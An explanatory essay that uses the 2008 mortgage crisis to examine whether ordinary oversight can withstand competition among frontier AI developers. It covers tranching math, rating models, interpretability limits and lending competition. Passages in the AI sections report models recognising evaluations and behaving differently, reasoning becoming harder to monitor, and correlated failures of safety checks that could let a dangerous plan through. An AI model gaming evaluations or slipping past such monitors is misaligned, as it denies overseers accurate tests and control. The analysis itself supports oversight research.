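# The 2008 financial crisis as an analogy for AI developers under competitive pressure

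## What failed in 2008 and why it is compared with AI development

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with American home loans that many borrowers could not repay. Banks had built securities out of those loans, selling them around the world but also keeping many themselves. When house prices fell, the losses ruined some of the largest financial firms in the United States and Europe and frightened lenders away from the rest. A deep recession followed. About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by January 2011, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel Congress created to explain the crisis, published its report.

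Banking was heavily supervised in 2008. Large banks had risk departments, outside auditors and government examiners working in their buildings. This interests people who write about artificial intelligence because frontier developers also compete hard with one another while having safety staff and outside testers. These developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people take 2008 as evidence that ordinary regulation could fail under such competition, while others cite the rescue and recovery as evidence that it copes.

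### One mortgage, from broker to investor

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. American lenders made $190 billion of them in 2001 and $625 billion in 2005, according to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, by Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008). Lenders sold most of these loans soon after making them. In 2005 and 2006, the subprime securities issued each year were worth about three quarters as much as that year's new subprime loans.

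*The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, traces one pool of mortgages from the Californian lender New Century to the final investors.

A broker or one of New Century's own salespeople found the borrower, typically in May, June or July of 2006, just after house prices had peaked. The most common loan had a low rate for two or three years and an adjustable rate afterwards. Some borrowers paid only interest at first, and some provided no documents proving their income. The sales staff's pay depended more on the volume of loans than on their quality. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the inquiry that at one point the company had sold its loans three months before making them.

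New Century took no deposits, so it borrowed the money it lent. Eight banks and securities firms, including Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns, supplied most of it through repo, a kind of short-term loan secured on assets, in this case the mortgages. These lenders earned interest for about two months. In August Citigroup bought the pool of mortgages, and New Century repaid its lenders and kept a premium, part of which went to the staff who had brought in the loans.

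Citigroup then securitised the loans by pooling them and selling investors claims on the payments from the pool. The claims came in tranches, with the junior tranches absorbing losses first and the senior ones last. Of roughly $946 million of securities, 78 per cent carried a triple-A rating, the highest grade. A bank in Citigroup's position normally took a percentage of the sale, but Citigroup chose instead to keep part of the most junior tranche, which would pay very well as long as the borrowers kept up their payments. The seller of the securities, rather than the buyers who relied on the grades, paid the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade the deal, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

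Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned mortgage company with an implicit government guarantee, bought an entire $154.6 million triple-A tranche with a starting yield of 5.46 per cent. Other senior tranches went to banks in Germany, Italy and France, an investment fund in China, the Kentucky Retirement Systems and a hospital.

The middle tranches were harder to sell, so Wall Street packaged them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built by pooling debts, often tranches of earlier mortgage pools, and slicing the pool again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes how one middle tranche from the New Century pool went into a CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III. The Swiss bank UBS underwrote Kleros, and a firm named Strategos managed it. Such managers earned regular fees in proportion to the assets they held. The rating agencies collected fees again.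 At least half of the Kleros bonds rated below triple-A went into other CDOs. Insurers, above all American International Group (AIG), took steady premiums for promising to cover losses on CDO tranches.

Almost everybody on this list earned money when the loan changed hands, and few of them stood to lose much if the borrower stopped paying within five years. This problem is called moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. But moral hazard doesn't fully explain what happened. Lenders usually had to buy back loans that broke the promises they had made about them, and New Century was receiving a great many of these claims before it failed. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept the supposedly safest CDO tranches because, according to the Commission, they believed their own models. Making firms bear their own losses works well against people who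 sell what they know to be bad, but it does much less about firms that are sincerely wrong, as an AI developer that misjudged its own model might well be.

### From New Century to Lehman Brothers

The quality of new subprime loans had been getting visibly worse for some time before the market shut in 2007, as Frankel (2009) noted in *The risk of relying on reputational capital*, a case study of New Century for the Bank for International Settlements. Home sales slowed in late 2006. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing or selling found that they could do neither, and began to default. The main dates after that are these:

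- April 2007: New Century, by then the second-largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy.
- June 2007: two hedge funds belonging to the investment bank Bear Stearns, both full of mortgage securities, collapsed.
- July 2007: Moody's downgraded mortgage securities in bulk, including three tranches of the New Century pool, which was less than a year old.
- August 2007: trouble at investment funds of the French bank BNP Paribas, one of which owned a piece of the same pool, helped set off the first panic.
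- 16 March 2008: JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns, with guarantees from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- 7 September 2008: the US Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac.
- 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy after officials had tried and failed to arrange a merger.

Lehman's failure set off a run, which is a rush by lenders or depositors to withdraw money before others do. According to the economics site Econlib, a money-market fund that held Lehman debt had to value its shares below the standard one dollar, and lenders then drew back from short-term markets in general. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, counted ten large institutions that failed, nearly failed or changed their structure that month. The Federal Reserve was already acting as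 lender of last resort, the central bank's role of lending to solvent firms when nobody else will, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on its second vote.

Well-informed people underestimated how far the subprime trouble could spread. In the summer of 2007, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary assured the public that it would stay contained. In March 2008, the month Bear Stearns fell, Ashcraft and Schuermann described seven points in the mortgage chain where one party knew more than another, and blamed five of them for the subprime collapse. They still wrote that it was "not clear that any additional regulation is warranted", because they thought the market was already correcting itself.

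### Who was supposed to be watching

Several federal agencies shared supervision of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examined national banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision examined savings institutions, and the Federal Reserve supervised the holding companies that owned them. The Federal Reserve could also set standards for mortgage lending. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw the big investment banks, and a separate office regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

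Supervisors protect against bank failure mainly through capital requirements, which set the share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that must come from its owners' money, so that the owners bear losses first. Regulators sometimes based the requirement on risk estimates from a firm's own statistical model, called an internal model. These models often produced a figure called value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed over a set period with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent.

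Firms had private overseers as well as public ones. Rating agencies graded securities, auditors checked accounts, and each firm had a board of directors and a risk department. New Century's auditor was KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms in the world. *Probe Faults New Century Management*, in National Mortgage News, reports that a court-appointed investigator later faulted KPMG for letting the company shrink its reserve for loan buy-backs in 2006, just as buy-back claims were rising sharply. The investigator estimated that New Century had understated the reserve by as much as 1,000 per cent in the third quarter of that year.

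Oversight was weaker for the lenders that made the loans than for the banks they supplied. Lenders like New Century were not banks, and Hennessey and colleagues judged that high-risk lending by such companies flourished because nobody regulated it effectively. Calling the system mature is fair for Citigroup but somewhat overstated for the firms that supplied it with loans.

### What the official inquiry concluded

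The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. It blamed failures of regulation, corporate governance and risk management, along with heavy borrowing, an ill-prepared government and a breakdown in ethics. Its finding that regulators had powers they did not use bears directly on AI. The SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, and the Federal Reserve could have set lending standards. The commission attributed their inaction to faith in self-correcting markets, pressure from the industry, and rules that let firms choose their own supervisor.

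Only the panel's six Democrats endorsed those conclusions. The four Republicans dissented, as KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) noted, and wrote two separate statements.

Hennessey and colleagues complained that the majority had described bad events instead of explaining the crisis. They offered ten causes, which Thomas (2011), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, called individually necessary and together sufficient. The first was that savings from China and the oil exporters poured into America and Europe and made risky borrowing cheap. Later causes include bad mortgages, mistaken ratings, banks that had all made the same bet, and too little capital. Their best evidence comes from other countries. Britain, Spain and Australia had housing bubbles with very different mortgage systems, and large firms failed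 in Iceland, Germany and Britain under different regulators, in many cases stricter ones. An explanation based on the habits of officials in Washington does not easily account for these cases.

The fourth Republican blamed the government. Wallison (2011), *Dissenting Statement*, argues that the crisis would not have happened without US housing policy. On this account, Congress and the housing department pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and others from 1992 to lend to people on lower incomes, which led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all mortgages in the country. The majority found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have met their overall housing targets without buying any subprime securities, although those purchases helped with some narrower targets. This reply is only partial because it leaves out the risky loans that the two companies bought or guaranteed directly,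 so it does not refute Wallison's count. The failures abroad are a bigger problem for his argument. Wallison answers that housing losses in other countries were small, but the three other Republicans looked at the same record and concluded that American housing policy was not enough to explain the crisis.

The lessons people draw from 2008 for AI depend a good deal on which of these accounts they accept. If the majority is right, regulators had adequate powers but failed to use them, so more determined regulators might have been enough. If Hennessey and colleagues are right, several differently designed systems of oversight failed at about the same time, which should worry anyone who hopes to make AI safe by designing a better agency. Wallison's account seems least useful to people who fear a race between companies, because it says the original push came from the government. But competition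 plays a part in his account too, since lenders had to compete for the same lower-income borrowers and lowered their standards as they did so.

### Who compares it with AI

Commentators have drawn on finance to discuss AI since at least 2023. That summer, seven American AI companies agreed at the White House to regulate themselves. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, published by INSEAD Knowledge at the French business school INSEAD, responded that the financial industry's experience had already shown the limits of self-regulation. It recommended independent risk officers within each firm as well as external regulators.

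Two more technical versions of the comparison followed in 2026. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, by Paech, summarises a working paper for the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, thinks governments now face the same problems that bank regulators failed to handle before 2008: firms that operate across borders, products that change faster than statutes, and companies that know far more than their supervisors. Paech discusses digital business as a whole, with AI as one part.

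*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers only frontier developers and the models they use internally. Mehta says the reforms after 2008 dealt with the banks' version of the problem and wants to copy them, so that a developer whose models grow more powerful must automatically adopt stronger safeguards, much as a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. One proposed measure multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. A very capable model in a sealed environment would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for reach. This precaution is sensible, given that American bank rules before the crisis required five times as much capital for a security rated BBB as for one rated triple-A, and a great many of the triple-A ratings were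 wrong.

These papers use the 2008 crisis to argue for more regulation like that applied to banks. None goes nearly as far as claiming that ordinary regulation could not withstand an AI race at all.

People also mention AI and financial crises together for two reasons that have little to do with this analogy. One is the worry that investment in AI is a bubble. If it burst, shareholders and lenders would lose money even if every model were safe. The other is the use of AI in finance. Paech reports that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, regard AI as a possible new source of systemic risk, because many institutions rely on a few suppliers and may all buy or sell at the same time. That is a problem for bank regulators, and it could arise without any race between AI developers.

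### The argument and the reply to it

Set out in steps, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Banking had mature oversight, public and private, and still failed badly enough to threaten the whole economy.
2. Opacity, competition for business, and dependence on the industry's own models did much to cause the failure.
3. Frontier AI development has the same three features.
4. Oversight of AI developers is weaker than oversight of banks was.
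5. So ordinary regulation will probably not stop competition between AI developers from doing serious harm.

The analogy depends mostly on its claim about causes, which is also the hardest to establish. Hennessey and colleagues would count cheap credit, thin capital and overnight borrowing as equally necessary, and an accident with an AI model would not need any of those. If opacity and competition caused damage only in combination with debt, their presence in AI development is weaker evidence for the analogy than it seems.

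INSEAD Knowledge observes that finance and AI both rely on opaque mathematical models that the executives in charge barely understand, and that boards and regulators understand even less. It considers this knowledge gap wider in AI.

It is also fairly clear that AI oversight is weak. Much of it relies on safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. The closest equivalent to a resident bank examiner would be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. European law requires testing and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mehta points out that it largely excludes systems built purely for internal use. Mehta also points out that neither of the two American agencies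 best placed to collect reports of AI incidents can compel a company to file one. According to Paech, European lawmakers had also agreed by May 2026 to postpone the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, some until 2028.

Proponents of the opposing view accept most of this history but argue that governance recovered after its disastrous failure in 2008. The panic was over by early 2009, and governments rewrote the rules. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the authorities had procedures ready, and Paech contrasts that comparatively orderly episode with the improvised responses to Bear Stearns and Lehman. Proponents conclude that regulators usually learn by failing, and that AI regulators can be expected to do the same.

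That reply assumes that a failure in AI would leave time to learn and something to repair. Finance had a long record of earlier crises to study, but AI has none, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Finance also had central banks, which can lend almost without limit when private lenders panic. If the harm from AI were lost money or broken services, governments might repair it in much the same way. But if someone used a stolen model to help release a pathogen, emergency loans could not reverse the harm.

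## Securities and AI models that outsiders cannot assess

According to the pessimistic argument, opacity was one cause of the 2008 crisis, and AI development is also opaque. Outsiders cannot easily tell what an AI model might do, just as investors could not easily tell how risky their mortgage securities were. But the securities were opaque because of how banks packaged fairly simple loans, whereas an AI model is hard to understand from the start, even for the company that trained it.

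### A safe security from two risky loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the packaging with a pool of two loans. Each loan has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. A bank sells two tranches of the pool, each promising $1. The junior tranche absorbs the first dollar of losses, so its owner gets nothing if either loan defaults. The owner of the senior tranche loses money only if both loans default.

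If the two defaults are independent, the chance of both happening is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky loans. The junior tranche is riskier than either loan, with a 19 per cent chance of failing. The two chances still add up to 20 per cent, as they did for the loans, because slicing a pool moves losses between investors without removing any. With three loans in the pool, the senior tranche fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the middle one 2.8 per cent, so two thirds of the money is in securities safer than any of the loans.

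All of this depends on how often the loans default together. Statisticians express that as a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the defaults are unrelated and 1 when the loans always default together or not at all. If p is each loan's chance of default, the chance that the senior tranche fails is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.10 and ρ at 0.3, that comes to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent. The senior tranche is nearly four times as risky as before, even though the loans themselves are no riskier. The table also includes the case in which the true default rate is 20 per cent.

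| Chance that the senior tranche fails | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | 1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| p = 0.20 | 4% | 8.8% | 20% |

An investor who wrongly assumed both a 10 per cent chance of default and no correlation could be facing almost nine times the expected risk, whereas the same mistake would only have doubled the risk for the owner of a single loan.

Correlation is much harder to measure than the default rate because it shows up mainly in bad years. Suppose house prices have a 90 per cent chance of rising, in which case 5 per cent of borrowers default, and a 10 per cent chance of falling, in which case 55 per cent do. The average default rate is 10 per cent, and the chance that two loans both default is 3.25 per cent. An analyst with data only from years when prices rose would see a 5 per cent default rate and no correlation, and would put the senior tranche's risk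 at 0.25 per cent. If prices then fell, the risk would be about 30 per cent.

Analysts of subprime securities were in much the same position. Coval and colleagues point out that large-scale subprime lending was recent, so records of defaults were scarce, and that many pools held loans from the same areas and years. On a conference call in March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors questioned the rating agency Fitch about its model. Fitch's staff replied that the model relied on house prices continuing to rise by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period.

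In the house-price example, the senior tranche fails when both mortgages default, and more than nine tenths of these double defaults happen when house prices fall. Most other investments tied to housing are losing money then too. Coval and colleagues liken senior tranches to catastrophe bonds, which pay well until a disaster strikes. A rating doesn't show that a loss is likely to coincide with other losses, because it measures only how likely the loss is.

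The agencies' software linked the loans in a pool with a formula called the Gaussian copula. The software draws a random number from a bell curve for each loan, and links the draws so that a low number for one loan makes a low number for another more likely. A loan counts as a default if its number falls in the lowest part of the curve, such as the lowest 10 per cent. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible losses for the pool. Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all sold or published versions of this model.

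The method is convenient because one correlation for each pair of loans determines how they default together. But anyone who uses it assumes that the correlation is the same in good years and bad ones. The bell curve adds the assumption that, for any correlation short of 1, the more extreme one loan's bad luck is, the less likely a second loan is to share it. A nationwide fall in house prices instead makes extreme bad luck more likely to be shared.

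### Slicing the slices again

Banks repeated this procedure when they built CDOs from the tranches of earlier pools. In the two-loan example, a bank can take the junior tranches of two separate pools, each with a 19 per cent chance of failing, and slice them again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches do. If the pools are unrelated, the chance of that is 3.6 per cent, so a tranche built from the riskiest parts of two pools appears safer than a single loan. But if the two junior tranches always fail together, the new senior tranche fails 19 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as a single loan.

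Coval and colleagues simulated this in larger deals, using 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. The correlation between bonds in the same pool was 0.20. The junior tranche of each pool took the first 6 per cent of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6 per cent, and the senior tranche took the rest. Under these assumptions, the senior tranches earned a triple-A rating and the middle ones the lowest investment-grade rating.

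They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced the pool in the same proportions, creating what traders called a CDO-squared. This time 94 per cent of the new securities qualified for triple-A, although they were backed entirely by tranches that had only just avoided a junk rating.

Raising the default rate from 5 to 10 per cent reduced the expected value of an ordinary pool's senior tranche by 0.01 per cent. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared, which had also started with a triple-A rating, lost half its expected value. A default rate of 7.5 per cent would hardly have changed the rating of the bonds themselves, but it lowered that tranche from triple-A to the triple-B range. Raising the correlation to 0.60 while keeping the default rate at 5 per cent reduced the tranche's expected value by a quarter.

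These numbers are illustrative, since the simulation imitates typical deals and not any particular market. It also understates how bad the actual losses were, because it assumes that bonds in different pools default independently, whereas subprime pools all depended on American house prices. An index of 20 subprime securities from early 2007, all rated triple-B, had traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar and stood at about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO built from tranches like those had almost nothing left to pay its investors. According to Moody's, CDOs of this kind, built on other structured securities, rose from 2.6 per cent of all CDOs in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

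The resilience of ordinary senior tranches matters for the comparison with AI because it shows that pooling and slicing did not by themselves make a security impossible to assess. Most of the fragility came from pooling and slicing a second time, using estimates that analysts treated as exact. Coval and colleagues think the mistake was fixable. An analyst who allowed for uncertainty in the default rate and the correlation between defaults would have given far fewer triple-A ratings. That would have hurt sales, because many investors and the capital rules for banks favoured top-rated securities.

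### How a seller can hide bad loans

Everyone involved could have been honest up to this point. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) studied what happens when the buyers' model is correct but the seller cheats. The buyers know the general odds of default, but only the seller knows which groups of loans are "lemons", meaning they are certain to default.

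Economists had regarded CDOs as protection against such a seller, because a few unexpected lemons would hurt only the junior tranche, and a seller who keeps that tranche shows confidence in the loans. The economist Peter DeMarzo formalized this in 2005 for a seller with a single CDO. Arora and colleagues considered a seller who creates many CDOs at once and decides which loans go into each.

The seller can use that choice to make one CDO much more likely to fail. Suppose each CDO holds 100 loans from 100 different groups, and each good loan has an even chance of default. (Arora and colleagues use loans this bad to keep the mathematics simple.) The CDO pays its owner unless more than 65 loans default. Without lemons, the chance of failure is about one in a thousand, and a few lemons in every CDO would not change it much. But if the seller puts 30 lemons into one CDO, all 30 default, about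 half of the other 70 probably do as well, and the chance of failure rises to 45 per cent. In larger pools, the share of good loans that default varies less by chance, so the seller needs a smaller share of lemons. In a pool of 10,000 loans with a similar safety margin, 3 per cent would be enough.

The seller therefore does best by concentrating the lemons in some of the CDOs, a tactic Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. They assume that every buyer can see which groups of loans went into every CDO on the market. The trap leaves evidence, because some of the CDOs share suspiciously many of the same groups. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a summary on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, gives the example of 1,000 CDOs built from 1,000 groups. If 30 of those groups were lemons, checking every possible set of 30 would mean checking more than 10⁵⁷ sets.

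There are better methods than checking every set, but Arora and colleagues showed that finding the trap amounts to solving the hidden dense subgraph problem, a search for an unusually well-connected cluster in a large random network. Computer scientists believed this problem was so hard that some had proposed an encryption scheme based on it. The theorem assumes they were right that no fast method exists. In that case, no real buyer can tell a rigged set of CDOs from an honest one, and in some versions of the model buyers cannot prove the rigging even after they have lost their money.

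Rigging does the most damage in all-or-nothing CDOs like the one above, where it can cost buyers more than the lemons themselves were worth. In the more usual kind, losses past the threshold reduce the payment gradually. If each group contains 100 loans, honest packaging of this kind cuts the cost of the lemons to very roughly 1 per cent of what it would be without CDOs. Rigged packaging cuts it only to roughly 10 per cent, which still leaves buyers better off than with the bare loans.

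No one knows whether any bank did this before 2008, and it would be hard to find out because there was no public record of the trades. Readers of the Princeton CITP summary objected that the theorem does not give the time needed to check a real CDO, and that a buyer might get by with an approximate answer. Boaz Barak, who wrote the paper with three others, conceded that they had not studied actual deals. He replied that their assumption covers typical cases as well as the hardest ones, and that buyers in practice ran simple random simulations, which would miss a trap anyway.

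The trap works only if buyers have not examined the loans, since they could otherwise recognise the lemons, and only if the seller controls how the loans are sorted. One reader suggested that both sides agree on a random-number generator to assign the loans, and Arora and colleagues describe tamper-proof designs of their own.

The best-known accusation of cheating was that a seller withheld information, which required no difficult mathematics. The same team's shorter paper for a general computing audience, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, recounts the SEC's 2010 allegation that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against mortgages, to choose particularly bad ones for a CDO named Abacus. Two European banks bought tranches without knowing about the selection and lost almost $1 billion within months.

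### Why an AI model is hard to read

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Billions of numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting text and, later, at carrying out tasks. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. Its developer can inspect every weight and still not know why the model gave a certain answer or what it would do in an untested situation.

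Interpretability researchers try to understand how AI models work internally. For years, their main obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use each neuron for several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead.

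In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was largely mistaken. The field's most famous example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape shared by both. When Goodfire researchers added ordinary design improvements to that model, without making it larger or changing its training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this account a working hypothesis.

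Other researchers were less convinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the reaction, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because researchers can recognise what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a decision, much as analysts could know the risk of each loan without knowing the risk of the pool.

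*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found some practical uses for single neurons in models whose weights are public. Neurons picked out harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as detectors trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for instance about cyberattacks, but most of the methods the paper tested seemed only to hide it. An outsider who only asked such a model questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

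Interpretability methods can also give false confidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparent signs of emotion from the standard analysis. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. Coval and colleagues wanted something close to this from the rating agencies.

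The large developers have lowered their aims for interpretability. Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks during 2025 and turned to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had also long hoped for a full account of how networks work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

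Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This is easier than inspecting a model's internal activity, but it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Developers therefore need to inspect internal activity directly, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that do this. One promising method, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, trains Claude to translate its own internal numbers into readable text.

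### How far the likeness goes

A mortgage CDO was opaque largely because reading it was more work than buyers were willing to do. Every tranche was backed by particular houses and borrowers. Even the simulated CDO-squared rests on only 4,000 bonds, which a team could check one at a time. An investor who sampled the files in a subprime pool would have found loans with no proof of income and could have declined to buy. Nobody can do the equivalent with an AI model, because reading its weights, however patiently, does not reveal the reasons for its behavior. AI models are therefore harder to assess than the securities were, and evidence that supervisors failed at the easier task gives some support to pessimists about AI oversight.

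The analogy is weaker for the gap in knowledge between sellers and buyers. Mortgage sellers often knew things that buyers did not, so requiring them to disclose more could have helped a lot. AI developers also know more than outsiders do, for example about their training data and test results. Disclosure would help there too, but it cannot reveal facts that the developers themselves don't know. The closest precedent in finance is therefore probably Citigroup, which trusted its own CDOs, rather than Abacus.

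Finance also had simpler alternatives. In a pass-through, every investor gets an equal share of whatever the pool pays, with no tranches and no correlation to estimate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had long sold mortgage securities that carried an implicit government guarantee. A regulator who distrusted CDO-squared deals could have told banks to stick to products like these. But no readable computer program does what a frontier AI model does, so banning opaque models would mean banning the technology. Cammarata's results offer some hope that this could change, since ordinary design changes made one network much easier to read without making it larger.

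AI models can be tested before release more thoroughly than mortgage securities could, because the only true test of a security was several years of repayments. A developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it, copy it, and alter its internals to see what changes. However, research cited by Mehta shows that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform differently on it, which reduces this advantage.

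The formula for the senior tranche applies to AI more directly than anything else in the mortgage story. Suppose a developer relies on two checks, one that reads a model's written reasoning and one that monitors its internal activity, and each misses a dangerous plan 10 per cent of the time. Both checks fail together 1 per cent of the time if their misses are unrelated, but 3.7 per cent of the time if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation seems likely, since an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could get past both. Failures may also be correlated across companies. Mehta warns that a trick for defeating one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before anyone has time to respond. Developers cannot estimate these correlations well until they have seen a good number of joint failures, but they want to avoid any joint failures involving the most serious dangers.

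## Competition and the fall in standards

Competition can push firms to take risks that they recognise and would rather avoid, which is why it matters so much to the pessimistic argument. It can also do harm more simply, because each additional firm is another that could make a mistake.

### One bad borrower and five lenders

Suppose a borrower who is certain to default applies for a mortgage, and each lender wrongly approves such people 30 per cent of the time. With only one lender, the borrower has a 30 per cent chance of getting the loan. With several, the borrower can go from one to the next, and ends up without a loan only if all of them refuse. When n lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance of getting a loan somewhere is:

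1 − 0.7ⁿ

If each lender independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving a loan, the chance that at least one approves it is 51 per cent with two lenders and 83 per cent with five, even though no lender has become less careful. Correlation made senior tranches riskier, but here it would reduce the risk. If all five lenders relied only on the same credit score, they would all make the same decision, and the chance would stay at 30 per cent.

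*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a more general version of this problem. In one example, several scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish the details. All of them mean well, but the details come out if even one overestimates the benefits, so publication becomes more likely as the group grows. If each AI developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 23 per cent with five developers and 40 per cent with ten.

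Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that anyone tempted to act alone should treat the restraint of equally well-informed people as evidence against acting. Developers who use similar tests will also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figures above. But a bad loan mostly hurts its owner, at least at first, whereas a reckless release could hurt everybody.

### Why lenders relax standards they would rather keep

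A lender that knows some of its applicants were rejected elsewhere has a reason to become stricter. If a first lender approves 90 per cent of 80 good borrowers and 30 per cent of 20 bad ones, it turns away 8 good borrowers and 14 bad ones. If those 22 people then borrow from a second lender, nearly two thirds of them will default. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, by Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), cites models from the early 1990s in which more competition therefore leads banks to tighten standards and charge higher rates.

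A boom weakens this reason for caution. In a 2006 model by Dell’Ariccia and Robert Marquez, each bank knows which of its own past customers are creditworthy, and worries that a new applicant may be another bank's reject. When the market expands, more of the applicants are new to every bank, so fewer of them are rejects. Checking applicants costs as much as before but catches fewer bad borrowers, so eventually the banks stop checking and lend to everyone. In this model, the looser standards leave banks and borrowers better off in total, but they also leave banks with worse loans and make a crisis more likely.

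Lenders may also relax their standards to win customers from one another. Suppose two lenders each earn $6 million a year if both check borrowers' incomes, and $4 million if neither does, because more loans go bad. If only one checks, the other takes most of its customers and earns $8 million, leaving the careful lender with $2 million. Each lender therefore earns $2 million more by not checking, whether or not its rival checks. So both stop checking and earn $4 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that forced both lenders to check would raise their earnings to $6 million each.

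### What the mortgage records show

Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, then economists at the International Monetary Fund, looked for these effects in more than 50 million American mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006. They measured lending standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders refused in each of 387 metropolitan areas. They followed each area over time and controlled for national trends and local house prices, incomes and unemployment.

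Subprime lenders refused about half of their applicants on average. They refused fewer in areas where applications were growing quickly, and late payments later rose more sharply in the areas where lending had grown fastest. An increase of about 65 per cent in the number of lenders was associated with a refusal rate about 3 percentage points lower, and with larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. When newcomers' share of the subprime applications in an area rose by 10 percentage points, the refusal rate of the lenders already there fell by about 1.5 points. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think that newcomers forced established lenders to lower their standards, partly because newcomers could borrow more cheaply.

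These effects were moderate and appeared mainly in the subprime market. Among prime lenders, whose customers had good credit records, the number of competitors made no clear difference. That fits the theory, because a lender with reliable information about an applicant has less reason to guess. It also suggests that competition and opacity do more damage together than either does alone, which would be worrying for AI, where both are present.

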